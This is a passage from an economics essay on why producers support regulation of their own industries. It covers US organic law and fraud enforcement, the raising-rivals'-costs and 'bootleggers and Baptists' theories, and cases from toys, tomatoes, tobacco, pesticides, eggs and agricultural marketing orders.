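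The Organic Foods Production Act made it illegal to sell food as organic unless it met a national standard. USDA would accredit private and state certifiers, who would inspect each farm and processor every year. Keating points out that this kept the existing certifiers in business and spared USDA from training its own inspectors. Farms with sales of $5,000 a year or less did not need a certificate. Anyone who knowingly sold ordinary food as organic faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and anyone who lied to get a certificate could lose eligibility for one for five years.

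The Act also addressed the growers' fear of a hostile secretary. It created a 15-member National Organic Standards Board with four farmers, two processors, one retailer, one certifier, three environmentalists, three consumer representatives and one scientist. Organic farmers could use natural substances unless the rules banned them, but could use synthetic ones only if the rules allowed them. The secretary had the final say on the regulations but could not allow a synthetic substance that the board had not proposed. Denmark's butter dairies had fought for a similar check on their minister 80 years earlier.

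### The draft of 1997

Congress gave USDA 540 days to write the detailed rules, but USDA took ten years. Its first draft, in December 1997, would have let farmers sell food as organic even if they had used genetically engineered seed or fertilised the field with sewage sludge. It would also have allowed irradiation, which kills germs in food by exposing it to radiation.

Growers who avoided sludge would have had to share the label with those who used it, so they and their most loyal customers both wanted sludge excluded. Lipson helped to organise the response. USDA received about 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, according to Food Quality & Safety. The comment period closed on 30 April 1998, and USDA dropped all three practices on 8 May. *Implementing The Organic Foods Production Act* (Organic Trade Association, 2003) dates the revised proposal to March 2000, the final rule to December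 2000, and full application to October 2002.

The industry united again a few months later, when Congress slipped a clause into a February 2003 spending law that would have let livestock farmers use ordinary feed wherever organic feed cost more than twice as much. According to Rawson's *Organic Agriculture in the U.S.* (2005), organic groups objected at once, joined by a few large food processors that had already spent money on complying. Congress repealed the clause in April, but the same law allowed sellers to label wild-caught seafood as organic. *What Does "Organic" Mean Now?* (2004), a law review article, calls this a distortion of the Act for business interests.

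### Growers against manufacturers

The 1990 Act banned synthetic ingredients from organic processed food. Keating writes that the organic community agreed to the ban when such foods were few and simple. Manufacturers soon found that they could not make these foods in large volumes without stabilisers and similar aids, and the standards board began approving synthetic ingredients despite the Act. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer from Maine, sued USDA. In *Harvey v. Veneman* (2005), a federal appeals court found that USDA's rules were more lenient than the Act on synthetic ingredients, certain non-organic natural ingredients, and converting dairy herds to organic methods.

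The ruling split the people who had asked for the law. Consumer groups and some food retailers welcomed it because they thought shoppers took "organic" to mean free of synthetics. Manufacturers feared they would have to drop hundreds of products or give up the seal and the higher prices it brought. The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, took the manufacturers' side and asked Congress to change the Act. In October 2005, negotiators added a clause to USDA's annual budget that undid the court's rulings on synthetic ingredients and dairy herds.

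An association that had wanted a strict law to protect the label was now asking for a looser one, because the market had changed its members' interests. A company that sold organic biscuits lost more from a ban on its baking aids than it could gain from a purer label. Sales kept growing afterwards, which may mean that shoppers did not mind the additives or did not know about them. These explanations are hard to tell apart for a credence good, so sales figures are a poor guide to whether a rule is too lax.

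Organic farmers disagreed over farm size. In January 2005 a newspaper described a Colorado dairy whose 5,300 organic cows ate almost nothing but grain and went outdoors mainly for exercise. The rules required "access to pasture" without saying how much. Smaller dairies said organic cows had to graze, while the Colorado operator replied that no farm in so dry a state could provide enough grass for a herd that large. The smaller farms eventually got most of what they wanted, and organic cattle must now graze at least 120 days a year.

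### Strawberries without soil

Traditional growers lost the dispute over soil. They see caring for the soil as the main point of organic farming, but some growers raise berries, tomatoes and lettuce in water or containers, with nutrients piped to the roots. Food Consumer's *Industry Watchdog* (2016) reported a complaint by the Cornucopia Institute, a group that campaigns for small organic farms, that USDA had quietly let certifiers approve more than 100 such operations. In 2017 the standards board narrowly declined to recommend a ban on growing in water, and federal courts upheld USDA's policy of allowing it in 2021 and 2022.

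Morath (2023), in *Regulating Organic*, calls it "quasi-greenwashing" when a company obeys the rules but profits from buyers who think the rules require more. The grower in Barsac who planted white grapes on unsuitable clay was in a similar position. But buyers' beliefs are an uncertain guide to what the rules should be. Nearly half the Californians in the 1989 survey thought organic food had to be free of residues, which no farmer can guarantee.

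Some dissatisfied farmers have responded through the Real Organic Project, which offers a label to add to the federal seal on food grown in soil or from animals kept on pasture. Morath finds that the traditional growers want to keep the federal programme because they consider ordinary farming much worse. The added label gives them a reputation they share with fewer producers, so fewer can damage it. Federal rules let a private certifier say that its standards are additional to the national ones but not that they are superior, which makes such a label harder to promote to hurried shoppers.

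### A levy refused and a rule withdrawn

Industries such as dairy and beef pay for joint research and advertising through a compulsory levy, known in the United States as a check-off. The Senate approved one for organic food in its 2002 farm bill, but the final law left it out. The Organic Trade Association sought one in 2015, and USDA published a proposal in January 2017. Advertising the word "organic" helps every organic producer whether or not they pay, so a voluntary fund would encourage free riding, which a compulsory levy limits. But many small farmers opposed the proposal because they distrusted the existing levies and expected large companies to control the money. USDA abandoned it in May 2018, citing uncertain support within the industry.

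Most of the organic industry wanted a stricter animal welfare rule. Some large egg companies kept hens in barns with a roofed porch and counted the porch as access to the outdoors. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, USDA issued a rule that would have stopped this and set minimum space for birds. The Trump administration delayed the rule and withdrew it in March 2018, arguing that the 1990 Act did not give USDA the power to make it. The Organic Trade Association sued USDA. USDA issued a similar rule in November 2023, but gave existing egg farms until January 2029 to provide the outdoor space.

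This history fits Stigler's account poorly. Producers wrote much of the Act, yet for years they could not get a rule that most of them supported. But the delay benefited a few large egg companies, and Stigler would have expected a small group with a lot at stake to do well.

### Grain that was never organic

Farmers who disagreed over the rules for cows and soil all opposed fraud, which had spread far beyond carrots. In 2019 a court sentenced four people to prison for selling at least $142 million of ordinary grain as organic. Their leader, who had claimed for seven years that the grain came from organic fields in Nebraska and Missouri, received more than ten years. A South Dakota case involved $71 million of grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018. When USDA revoked the certificates of the businesses involved, the people behind them set up new brokerage firms and kept trading, because brokers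 did not need a certificate. In 2022 prosecutors charged a Minnesota farmer with fraud involving another $46 million. He had a certificate and allegedly showed it to buyers while using synthetic fertiliser and pesticides.

The $10,000 penalty set in 1990 might have deterred a market gardener, but frauds of this size had to be dealt with under criminal law. They also did more damage than their value suggests, because much of the grain fed organic livestock.

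Imports were harder to police. In 2017 investigators found that three shiploads of "organic" corn and soybeans, each weighing at least 36 million pounds, had come from uncertified farms around the Black Sea. About 21 million pounds of one cargo had already gone to customers, mostly as animal feed. USDA then compared what farms in the region sold with what their land could grow, and investigated suspicious shipments. About 60 percent of certified operations there lost their certificates. The region's share of the value of American organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49 percent in 2016 to 21 percent in 2018.

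The evidence from India is weaker. In January 2021 USDA announced that it would stop accepting certifiers approved by an Indian government agency, because audits had repeatedly found their checks inadequate. The number of certified operations fell from 4,023 to 1,471 once they all needed a USDA-accredited certifier. USDA takes the drop as a sign of how much non-compliant activity there may have been, but some honest exporters may have found the new certificate too costly or not obtained one in time.

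### The enforcement rule and its first results

Congress ordered tighter enforcement in the 2018 farm bill. USDA's rule took effect on 20 March 2023, and businesses had until 19 March 2024 to comply. Most brokers, traders and importers now need organic certification. Every organic shipment from abroad needs an electronic import certificate, which officials can compare with customs records. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5 percent of the businesses they certify, and must check each year that a business has not sold more organic food than it grew or bought. USDA estimated the rule's annual cost at about $19 million and its annual benefit at about $33 million.

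The industry had asked for much of this. USDA's *Organic Insider*, a 2026 bulletin, lists industry requests as one reason for the rule, and most of the roughly 1,500 public comments supported it. Just Food's *US tightens organic regulations to weed out fraud* reported that the Organic Trade Association "applauds" the rule and calls it the biggest change since the programme began. Some of those who had to comply were less happy. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025) described the pressure on farmers and certifiers eleven months after the compliance deadline.

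The import paperwork, at least, is working. Tucker (2026), in *National Organic Program (NOP) Update*, counts 302,599 import certificates from March 2024 to early December 2025 and reports that 95 percent matched customs filings in 2025. That year officials diverted 12,000 tonnes of goods worth about $7.7 million from the organic trade into the ordinary market. In the first half of 2026 they blocked more than 417 tonnes worth over $8.3 million, according to a USDA bulletin reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026). The later goods were worth about 30 times as much per tonne, so officials seem to have been catching more expensive products and less bulk grain.

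A high match rate shows that importers file the right documents, but it doesn't prove that the food is organic. Officials also block only a tiny share of organic imports to the United States, which included $828 million of beef from Australia and Uruguay alone in 2025. This could mean that little fraud remains or that officials miss most of it. USDA's audits in those two countries found no major violations, which is modest evidence that little fraud remains.

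Domestic penalties remain light. USDA received 755 complaints in the 2025 financial year, resolved 700 cases and imposed just over $845,000 in civil penalties, or about $1,200 per resolved case. Many complaints are minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) reports that 69 percent of the cases open at the end of 2023 concerned uncertified businesses making organic claims, and only 12 percent concerned fraud. Most closed cases ended when the business agreed to comply.

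Tucker, who runs the programme, says the remaining weaknesses include poor data from certifiers and difficulty punishing foreign companies. There are also fewer staff to address them. The Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* reports staff cuts of about 30 percent at the organic programme and USDA. The head of the Organic Trade Association gave a similar estimate for USDA, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture*.

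### A lasting law and a disputed word

The Act has lasted 36 years, and in January 2025 it covered 47,566 certified operations at home and abroad. Organic sales rose from $1.25 billion in 1989 to about $76 billion in 2025. The law does not explain all of that growth, because sales were already growing by about 24 percent a year in the 1980s, without any national standard, and growth slowed to about 20 percent a year in the decade or so after 1990. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and nobody knows how the market would have fared if there had been more scandals like the carrot one. The law did give "organic" a single legal meaning that supermarkets and foreign suppliers could use and prosecutors could enforce.

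People still disagreed about whether the legal meaning of "organic" was the right one. The 1990 campaign had united people who wanted to change farming with people who wanted a bigger market, and a national standard served both. The bigger market then attracted companies such as General Mills, Kraft and Walmart, along with producers who could meet the standard more cheaply and had reason to keep it from becoming stricter. None of the later disputes led a major group to ask Congress for repeal. Each side wanted to control the definition because the label was valuable.

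Members of the Organic Trade Association returned to Capitol Hill in September 2026. Crawford (2026) reports in *What's holding organic back?* that they asked for stronger enforcement, more support for American organic farms and steadier trade policy. They were also worried about doubts over the label's integrity and competition from food sold as "regenerative", a claim about farming methods that sellers can make without an organic certificate.

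## How to tell protection of a reputation from an attack on rivals

The produce groups that wrote to the Senate in 2010 to oppose the exemption for small farms may have wanted to protect a shared reputation or to burden small growers. The rule a producer asks for is usually better evidence of motive than the wording of the request, because a rule that repairs a reputation differs in its details from one that cripples competitors.

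### How a rule can hurt competitors more than its supporters

Suppose a new law makes every toy maker run a safety programme that costs $1 million a year, whatever the maker's size. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that sells $100 million of toys and 20 percent for one that sells $5 million. If each makes 10 cents of profit on a dollar of sales, the large company's profit falls from $10 million to $9 million. The small company's $500,000 profit becomes a $500,000 loss, so it closes. If ten companies of that size close, customers have $50 million to spend elsewhere. The large company recovers the $1 million if it wins a fifth of those sales. If it wins half, its profit rises to $11.5 million, even if the programme makes no toy safer.

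Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to ruin smaller ones. The large firm loses money faster than its victims and can only hope to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they all survive, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

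They also worked out when the strategy is profitable. If a rule adds $1 to the cost of each extra unit that small competitors make, they cut back and the price rises, but by less than $1 because buyers cut back too. If the large firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by 1/(1 + *e*/((1 − *s*)*f*)) dollars. Here *s* is the large firm's market share, *e* is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and *f* is the percentage by which small firms increase their output for the same price rise. If *s* is one half, *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, the price rises by 50 cents, and the large firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If *e* is 4, the price rises by only 20 cents. The strategy therefore works best with goods that people keep buying when the price rises.

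### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win respectable support. When Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, which reviewed proposed federal regulations, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of them. He compared these rules to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they get the Sunday trade. The bootleggers can keep quiet because the Baptists have already given politicians a good reason to vote yes.

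In Yandle's story different people hold the two motives, but one company can have both. Suppose a scandal over lead has cut every toy maker's sales by a quarter, and the safety programme would bring the buyers back. The large company would spend $1 million on the programme and regain $2.5 million of profit, so it gains even if no competitor closes, and gains more if some do. The small company would regain only $125,000, too little to cover the $1 million, so it will oppose the law however careful it is.

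Suppose instead that the programme costs every maker 1 percent of its normal sales. The large company still pays $1 million, but the small one pays $50,000 and gains more than that, so both support the law. A large company that cares only about the shared reputation has no reason to prefer the flat charge, so one that insists on it probably wants fewer competitors.

### Five tests

Supporters seldom admit to wanting fewer competitors, so the evidence has to come from the rule itself and from what they ask for later. Five tests are useful, though an innocent supporter can fail any one of them:

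1. Does the rule deal with something that harms buyers and that they cannot see for themselves? Without a hidden fault, there is no shared reputation for the rule to protect.
2. Do supporters want it stricter where only they already comply? Yandle gives the example of American fuel-economy standards, where officials chose how fast the requirement rose each year. Makers of small, economical cars had reason to want large increases early. A careful firm will often comply already, so this counts against the supporter only if the extra strictness does little for buyers.
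3. Does the rule reduce the amount on sale? As with the ten firms, a standard that gives buyers quality worth its cost tends to raise output, and one that they do not value reduces it.
4. Does it shut out goods that buyers think are better? A rule that protects quality should let them in.
5. Who asks for exemptions? A supporter who wants one for itself is asking to bind others only. A small firm that asks for one may simply face a high fixed cost.

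### Toy makers and their laboratories

In September 2007, after recalls of Chinese-made toys, the board of the Toy Industry Association asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory for all toys sold in the United States. According to *Toy Makers Seek Standards for U.S. Safety* (2007), companies would have to hire independent laboratories to check a share of their toys, as the leading makers already did. The association's chairman blamed the recalls on "a few manufacturers" (Quality Digest, *Ensuring Toy Safety*, 2007). Recalls over hazardous materials had affected only about 0.3 percent of the three billion toys imported from China that year, an industry spokesman told The New York Times (2008).

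An industry that wants a law because of 0.3 percent of its imports is behaving as the theory of shared reputation predicts. Makers that had recalled nothing also lost sales that Christmas, and parents cannot see lead in paint. The large makers already ran checks, but this fits either motive, since a careful firm and a predatory one would both want rivals to pay the costs they already pay.

The law Congress passed in August 2008 set strict limits on lead and required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. A year later, Claims Journal (2009) reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had quietly let Mattel use its own laboratories. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small makers, protested that Mattel had recalled 12.7 million toys since 2007. But the law allowed "firewalled" laboratories, which belong to a manufacturer but have safeguards against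 pressure from its managers. The commission later approved two more of Mattel's, finding that they would protect children at least as well as an outside laboratory, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. By then it recognised 11 company laboratories and nearly 250 independent ones, according to In Compliance Magazine.

Mattel's exemption suggests an attack on rivals, because only a large company can afford its own testing laboratory. But the exemption changed only who did the testing, not the limits on lead. The association had also asked for independent laboratories in 2007, so avoiding them was probably not its purpose. Its members gained an advantage over small makers, but fear for the industry's reputation explains its request better. In 2011 Congress reduced the small makers' disadvantage by excusing very small ones from some of the outside tests, though not the one for lead in paint.

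### Cherries and tomatoes

The Department of Justice objected to the Michigan tart cherry plan because the board could tighten the standard in years of heavy crops. If the purpose was to protect a reputation, it is hard to see why a cherry that was good enough when the crop was small should fail when the crop is large.

McQuade and colleagues reply that the department probably overlooked the poor quality that results when nobody can trace a basket of cherries to a farm. This is a good argument for a fixed standard, but a weak one for a standard that changes with the harvest. It is even weaker for tart cherries, because most of them go to food manufacturers, who can inspect what they buy. The order that took effect in 1996 also let the industry openly hold back part of a large crop, so growers clearly wanted to control supply.

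Florida's tomato growers had a similar federal order. A committee of growers set a minimum grade for winter tomatoes leaving the state's main growing area, and the grade depended heavily on shape and smoothness. One company grew the UglyRipe, a lumpy, ridged tomato bred for flavour that sold under its own name for more than ordinary tomatoes. The committee refused to exempt it, so for several winters the company could not legally ship misshapen UglyRipes out of state. The Department of Agriculture overruled the committee in 2007.

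Many shoppers preferred the UglyRipe, and the rule excluded it for a feature they could see for themselves. Because the tomato had its own brand name, a disappointed customer would have blamed the brand before blaming Florida. The committee did have one reasonable worry, that growers might start selling ordinary rejects as "ugly" tomatoes. The department dealt with this by requiring the company to keep its tomatoes identifiable from the field onwards, which protected Florida's name without keeping the UglyRipe off the market.

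### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In the 2000s Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups supported it, and it became law in June 2009.

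The 2009 US Tobacco Control Act, which Philip Morris supported, restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than Marlboro does. New cigarettes needed FDA authorization, while products already on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay. The rule was strict on new products but not on the market leader's existing ones, which made the leader's position harder to challenge. But the law also banned packet labels like "light", which had misled smokers about the danger, and Philip Morris sold the best-known light brand. The FDA's fees also rise with a company's market share, so Philip Morris paid the most.

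Concern for a shared reputation doesn't explain much about Philip Morris's support for federal regulation. Smokers know whose cigarettes they buy, and careful makers weren't suffering for the carelessness of others. Philip Morris said it wanted clear and predictable federal rules, which may be true, but a settled market also suited it as the market leader. A fall in output wouldn't reveal the company's motive, because the health groups also wanted people to buy fewer cigarettes. Of all these cases, this one is closest to Yandle's Sunday closing laws, but that doesn't mean the law was bad.

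### Climate rules that hurt competitors more

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the scandalous ones. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, looked for a pattern across thousands of companies. The study begins with a model of two firms that sell the same good and face a rule that raises both their costs. If the price is 20 minus their combined output and neither firm has any costs before the rule, each earns about 44. If the rule adds 1 a unit to the first firm's costs and 6 to the second's, the first firm's profit rises to 64 and the second's falls to 9. If it adds 4 and 6, both firms lose. The first firm gains only if its cost increase is less than half its competitor's. If a foreign firm that is exempt from the rule also sells in the market, the first firm's increase must be less than a third of its domestic competitor's.

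Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse-gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated how much the bill would have cost each company's competitors from how many of them were in places where power stations relied heavily on coal. A company whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed to these costs than average was about 70 percent more likely than usual to lobby for the bill. A company's own exposure made no significant difference.

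This evidence shows a tendency, and Kennard calls it purely correlational. Location is a rough guide to cost, and gaps in the data reduced the sample from 8,216 companies to 2,722 in one test and 531 in the other. Single cases are also hard to interpret. The aluminium company Alcoa backed the bill and ran nearly 70 percent of its smelting on hydroelectric power, while its competitor Noranda depended on coal and threatened to move to Mexico. Yet the London Metal Exchange sets the world price of aluminium, and the United States imported about 60 percent of what it used. By Kennard's own reasoning about foreign firms, Alcoa would have needed a very large advantage to profit from Noranda's trouble, so it may have had other reasons for backing the bill.

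The electricity company Xcel Energy is a clearer example. In 2004 it opposed a Colorado rule requiring utilities to use more renewable energy, but voters passed it. Xcel found that it could comply easily, while the older gas plants that competed with it could not. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter version. Xcel could not have been protecting a reputation for quality, because a customer's electricity is the same however the company generates it, but it may have wanted to look responsible. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program suggests that companies that opposed weaker federal rules on car fuel economy and methane may have wanted both an edge over higher-cost competitors and a "green" image.

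### Chemical makers against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent and been the only seller. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) explains why a company would want its own invention banned. Once a patent runs out, other firms can sell cheap copies. A ban removes the copies from the market and leads farmers to buy the company's newer, patented product.

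Perlman investigated how common this was by studying American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and companies' requests to change them. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that the companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for tighter limits on their own less profitable products.

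Perlman's book *Regulating Risk* (2023) attributes this less to political power than to information. Regulators depend on companies for data and may restrict an old pesticide if nobody proves it safe, so a company can get one restricted by publishing bad news about it or declining to pay for new studies. The tactic is rarer in medicine. Perlman found about 200 cases since 2000 in which someone asked the FDA whether a company had withdrawn a drug because it was unsafe or ineffective. Companies tried something similar in nine of these cases and succeeded in three.

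These findings are harder to dismiss than a single lawsuit, but they don't show that the stricter limits were mistaken. Older pesticides may have dangers that Perlman's measures missed, and a company that wants a ban still has to give the regulator a reason. Whether or not that reason is good, a ban raises costs for farmers who relied on the cheap version.

### When a selfish request produces a good rule

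A rule's effect on buyers does not depend on why somebody wanted it. A limit on lead protects a child just as well if a large company supported it to burden a smaller rival. Salop and Scheffman point out that a strategy that raises costs and prices without increasing demand makes society worse off. If a strategy also makes the good worth more to buyers, they may gain even at a higher price, as in the example of the ten firms.

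Self-interest may even be necessary to get a rule passed. In Kennard's model, helping the less prepared firm comply can lead to a weaker rule, because the better-prepared firm then has less to gain and lobbies less. A politician who wants a strict law may have to leave its strongest supporter some advantage. The prospect of that advantage might also encourage firms to invent cleaner or safer methods, a possibility that Puller (2006) examines.

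This defence works best for rules that have a good purpose, so it does little to justify the tomato committee. Even when a rule has a good purpose, its supporters may slip in conditions that only they can meet. Yandle recommends that legislators state the result they want and let each firm choose how to achieve it, because a rule that prescribes a method tends to favour firms that already use it. This doesn't fully solve the problem. Lawmakers set a lower fuel-economy target for trucks than for cars, and manufacturers sold more sport utility vehicles, which counted as trucks.

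Legislators can also learn about large firms' motives by offering to pay for small firms' tests. Offering to exempt small firms would reveal less, because a large firm that sincerely wants to protect the industry's reputation might object that untested goods could still damage it. If the government pays, all goods are tested, so a large firm that still objects can no longer cite the industry's reputation as its reason, though it may dislike the tax that funds the tests.

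## What keeps such coalitions together and what breaks them

Producers with different motives can support the same bill, but some of these coalitions fall apart before it passes. A law can outlast the coalition behind it, because repeal needs a new vote and producers who have adapted to a rule may have little reason to seek one. Agreement on what the law should require often breaks down first. The American organic law has lasted 36 years, but growers and manufacturers were fighting over synthetic ingredients by 2005. Denmark kept its compulsory butter mark for 85 years, but the dairies fell out with the ministry over its terms within four years.

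### Which producers can share a standard

Evans and Guinnane worked out when two different groups of producers can share one standard that buyers will believe. Their historical case was the German credit cooperatives, which were small banks. A mainly urban group argued that the public confused its banks with those of a rural group, so that bad news about one hurt the other. An 1889 law required every cooperative to be audited every two years, but afterwards each group still complained that the other's low standards were damaging it.

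In the model, customers know which group a producer belongs to but learn the quality only after buying. They never return to the same producer, though they may later buy from another member of its group. Each group has an auditor who can force members to supply high quality, but will do so only if doing so is profitable. Suppose each producer expects four customers a period. Two are new, one last bought from the producer's own group, and one last bought from the other group. High quality is worth 10 to a customer. It costs 4 to serve each of the first three customers and nothing to serve the fourth. Money received next period is worth nine tenths as much as money received now.

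A group with its own auditor wins back one extra customer by supplying high quality. That customer pays 10 next period, worth 9 now, so the auditor requires high quality only if it costs a producer 9 or less. If both groups share an auditor and a standard, high quality wins back two customers, who pay 20 and cost 4 more to serve, a gain worth 14.4 now. The joint auditor therefore requires high quality whenever the average cost of supplying it across the two groups is 14.4 or less. If high quality costs one group 6 and the other 16, the average is 11, so a joint auditor would require it from both groups, while separate auditors would require it only from the first.

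But buyers must believe that the joint auditor will not quietly excuse the group with higher costs. In this example, he would gain by excusing that group if its cost were above 18, the value of the two customers it wins back. So a common standard is credible only if the groups' costs cannot differ too much.

A shared reputation also requires that each extra customer cost less to serve than the one before, as might happen in a trade where practice improves skill. High quality in one group then brings satisfied customers to the other, which makes high quality more profitable there too. If every customer cost the same to serve, the auditor would gain nothing by matching the two groups' quality, and buyers would know it. Evans and Guinnane suggest that where these conditions fail, the likely purpose of compulsory licensing is to restrict competition.

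Evans and Guinnane also find that a group with high costs gains more from a common standard than one with low costs, at least when costs are evenly spread. A small group gains more than a large one, because its customers seldom encounter it again and it can hardly build a reputation alone. A very large group is nearly indifferent to the standard. They do not model departures, but their results suggest that a modest fee or an unwelcome clause could persuade a large group with low costs to leave. Fleckinger and colleagues likewise expected the producers with the lowest costs to leave first.

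Small groups may still complain more, because the common standard mostly reflects the large group's costs. Small firms, whatever the size of their group, may also resist a rule with high fixed costs, even if they badly need the shared name.

### What weakens the agreement

Firms that build their own brands need the group's name less, and they may dislike joint advertising because it suggests to shoppers that all producers' goods are alike. Sharing a name still has some advantages. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, find that two firms under one brand free ride on each other in the long run, but are less tempted in the short run to exploit a good reputation by cutting quality.

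New competitors with lower prices can make a standard less valuable to the producers who pay for it. In the 1960s, Florida's tomato growers faced growing imports from Mexico and chose grade and size rules that favoured their own tomatoes. Their incomes rose, but only for a few years. Consumers sought legal action, the dispute strained trade relations, and the growers eventually lost the restrictions.

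An exemption can have a similar effect within a country. In 2010 produce groups had wanted a food safety bill, but they withdrew their support because it exempted some small farms.

Producers may also forget why they wanted the rule. A scandal makes the benefit of a standard obvious, but if the standard prevents further scandals, producers see only its cost. This might help explain why Denmark and Japan ended their compulsory export schemes in the 1990s. But buyers had other ways to judge quality by then, so it is hard to tell whether producers forgot the benefit of the rule or needed it less.

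### The egg bill

In July 2011 the United Egg Producers, whose members kept at least 90 percent of America's laying hens, agreed with its longtime opponent, the Humane Society of the United States, to seek a federal cage standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*, about 95 percent of American eggs came from hens in plain wire cages, which typically gave each hen 67 square inches, less than a sheet of office paper. The proposed law would have nearly doubled that space over 15 or 16 years and required perches, nesting boxes, scratching areas and cartons that stated how the hens were housed.

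The egg producers preferred the pact to the series of state laws against cramped cages that they faced, as reported in *Egg industry, Humane Society propose cage laws* (Jalonick, 2011). Californian voters had passed one in 2008 with nearly 64 percent of the vote. The producers' president said they could not win such ballots even if they raised millions of dollars. Under the pact, the Humane Society suspended ballot campaigns in Oregon and Washington and accepted larger cages, after previously insisting on no cages.

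A voluntary code was a risky alternative to a federal law. The producers already had a code that set a minimum space for each hen, and plaintiffs had sued them, alleging that they used it to reduce the egg supply and raise prices. The law would have protected them from that accusation and bound farmers who refused to join the code.

The pact had limited support within the industry from the start. The United Egg Producers' executive committee approved it in several votes without putting it to the membership, and the directors in favour reportedly represented only 45 percent of the industry. Smaller producers formed Egg Farmers of America to oppose it. One member said that new cages would cost $25 to $30 a hen, nearly four times the price of ordinary ones, and that converting a flock of 300,000 would cost $8 million or $9 million. Only farms with fewer than 3,000 hens were exempt. A United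 Egg Producers study estimated that the change would require an extra $2.6 billion of investment across the industry and raise the shop price by 6 cents a dozen by 2030.

The most powerful opponents were farmers the bill would not have covered. Beef and pork groups and the American Farm Bureau Federation feared that a federal rule on hens would lead to rules on cattle and pigs. The sponsors limited the bill to eggs and reportedly agreed to abandon it if anyone tried to extend it to other livestock, but this did not satisfy these groups. The Humane Farming Association also opposed the bill, but because it would have kept hens in cages.

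The 2012 version of the egg bill attracted 153 cosponsors in the House but never came to a vote in either chamber. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the farm bill, which Congress had to pass anyway. A senator warned that it would "bring the farm bill down", and in June 2013 a House committee rejected the attempt. The pact's original deadline for getting a law passed was June 2012. Both sides extended it several times, but WATTAgNet's *Egg Bill isn't dead yet, says United Egg Producers president* reports that the pact lapsed in October 2013.

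On 14 February 2014 the producers told their members that they had given up trying to pass the egg bill (AASV, *UEP backs off effort to pass Egg Bill*). They and the Humane Society also agreed to end their formal relationship (The Poultry Site, *US Egg Producers Step Back from Egg Bill, Welfare Campaign Group*, 2014). The Humane Society's president blamed Congress and "bullying and lobbying by other sectors of animal agriculture" (Agri-Pulse, *Egg producers, Humane Society end joint effort on egg bill*, 2014).

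Humane Farming Association's *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) gives a more cynical account, in which the producers never expected the bill to pass and mainly wanted the Humane Society to endorse larger cages. They got that endorsement, but they also kept looking for other legislation to attach the egg bill to until late 2013, which suggests that they wanted the law as well.

### Growers who vote on their own rules

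Unlike most laws, American marketing orders come up for periodic votes by growers, so they provide the nearest thing to a measured record of how long producers support rules on themselves. Under a 1937 law, growers of a crop in one region can ask the Department of Agriculture to bind every firm that packs and ships it to common rules on things like grade, size and ripeness. Two thirds of the growers, by number or by volume, must approve. The department can end an order that later loses their support.

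Johnson, Brady and McCluskey (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Duration of Agricultural Marketing Orders*, studied 57 orders for fruit, vegetables, nuts and similar crops that were active at some point between 1974 and 2019. By 2019, 29 had ended. USDA ended the Washington apricot order in 2023, and USDA (2024) announced the end of the cranberry order after a vote failed to show enough support, bringing the total to at least 31. Even so, Johnson and colleagues estimate that an order has an even chance of surviving to about 50 years.

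Growers most often cited tension and lack of support within the industry as the reason for ending an order, doing so in more than 40 percent of cases. Orders were more likely to end as they aged and less likely to end if the crop was valuable. The strongest predictor of survival was a parallel voluntary agreement among the packers and shippers. But 27 of the 28 surviving orders had such an agreement, as did 24 of the 29 that ended, so the finding depends on only six orders without one.

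Average farm size made no significant difference, which is evidence against the prediction that large producers leave first. However, Johnson and colleagues used census averages for whole states and types of crop, which may be a poor guide to who voted to leave. The votes of California's peach and nectarine growers are more direct evidence.

The peach order dated from 1939 and the nectarine order from 1958. In early 2011, 63 percent of the nectarine growers who voted wanted to keep their order, but they produced only 36 percent of the fruit, according to Fruit Growers News' *USDA dissolves marketing orders* (2011). On average, growers who voted to end the order produced about three times as much fruit as those who voted to keep it. The peach vote was almost identical.

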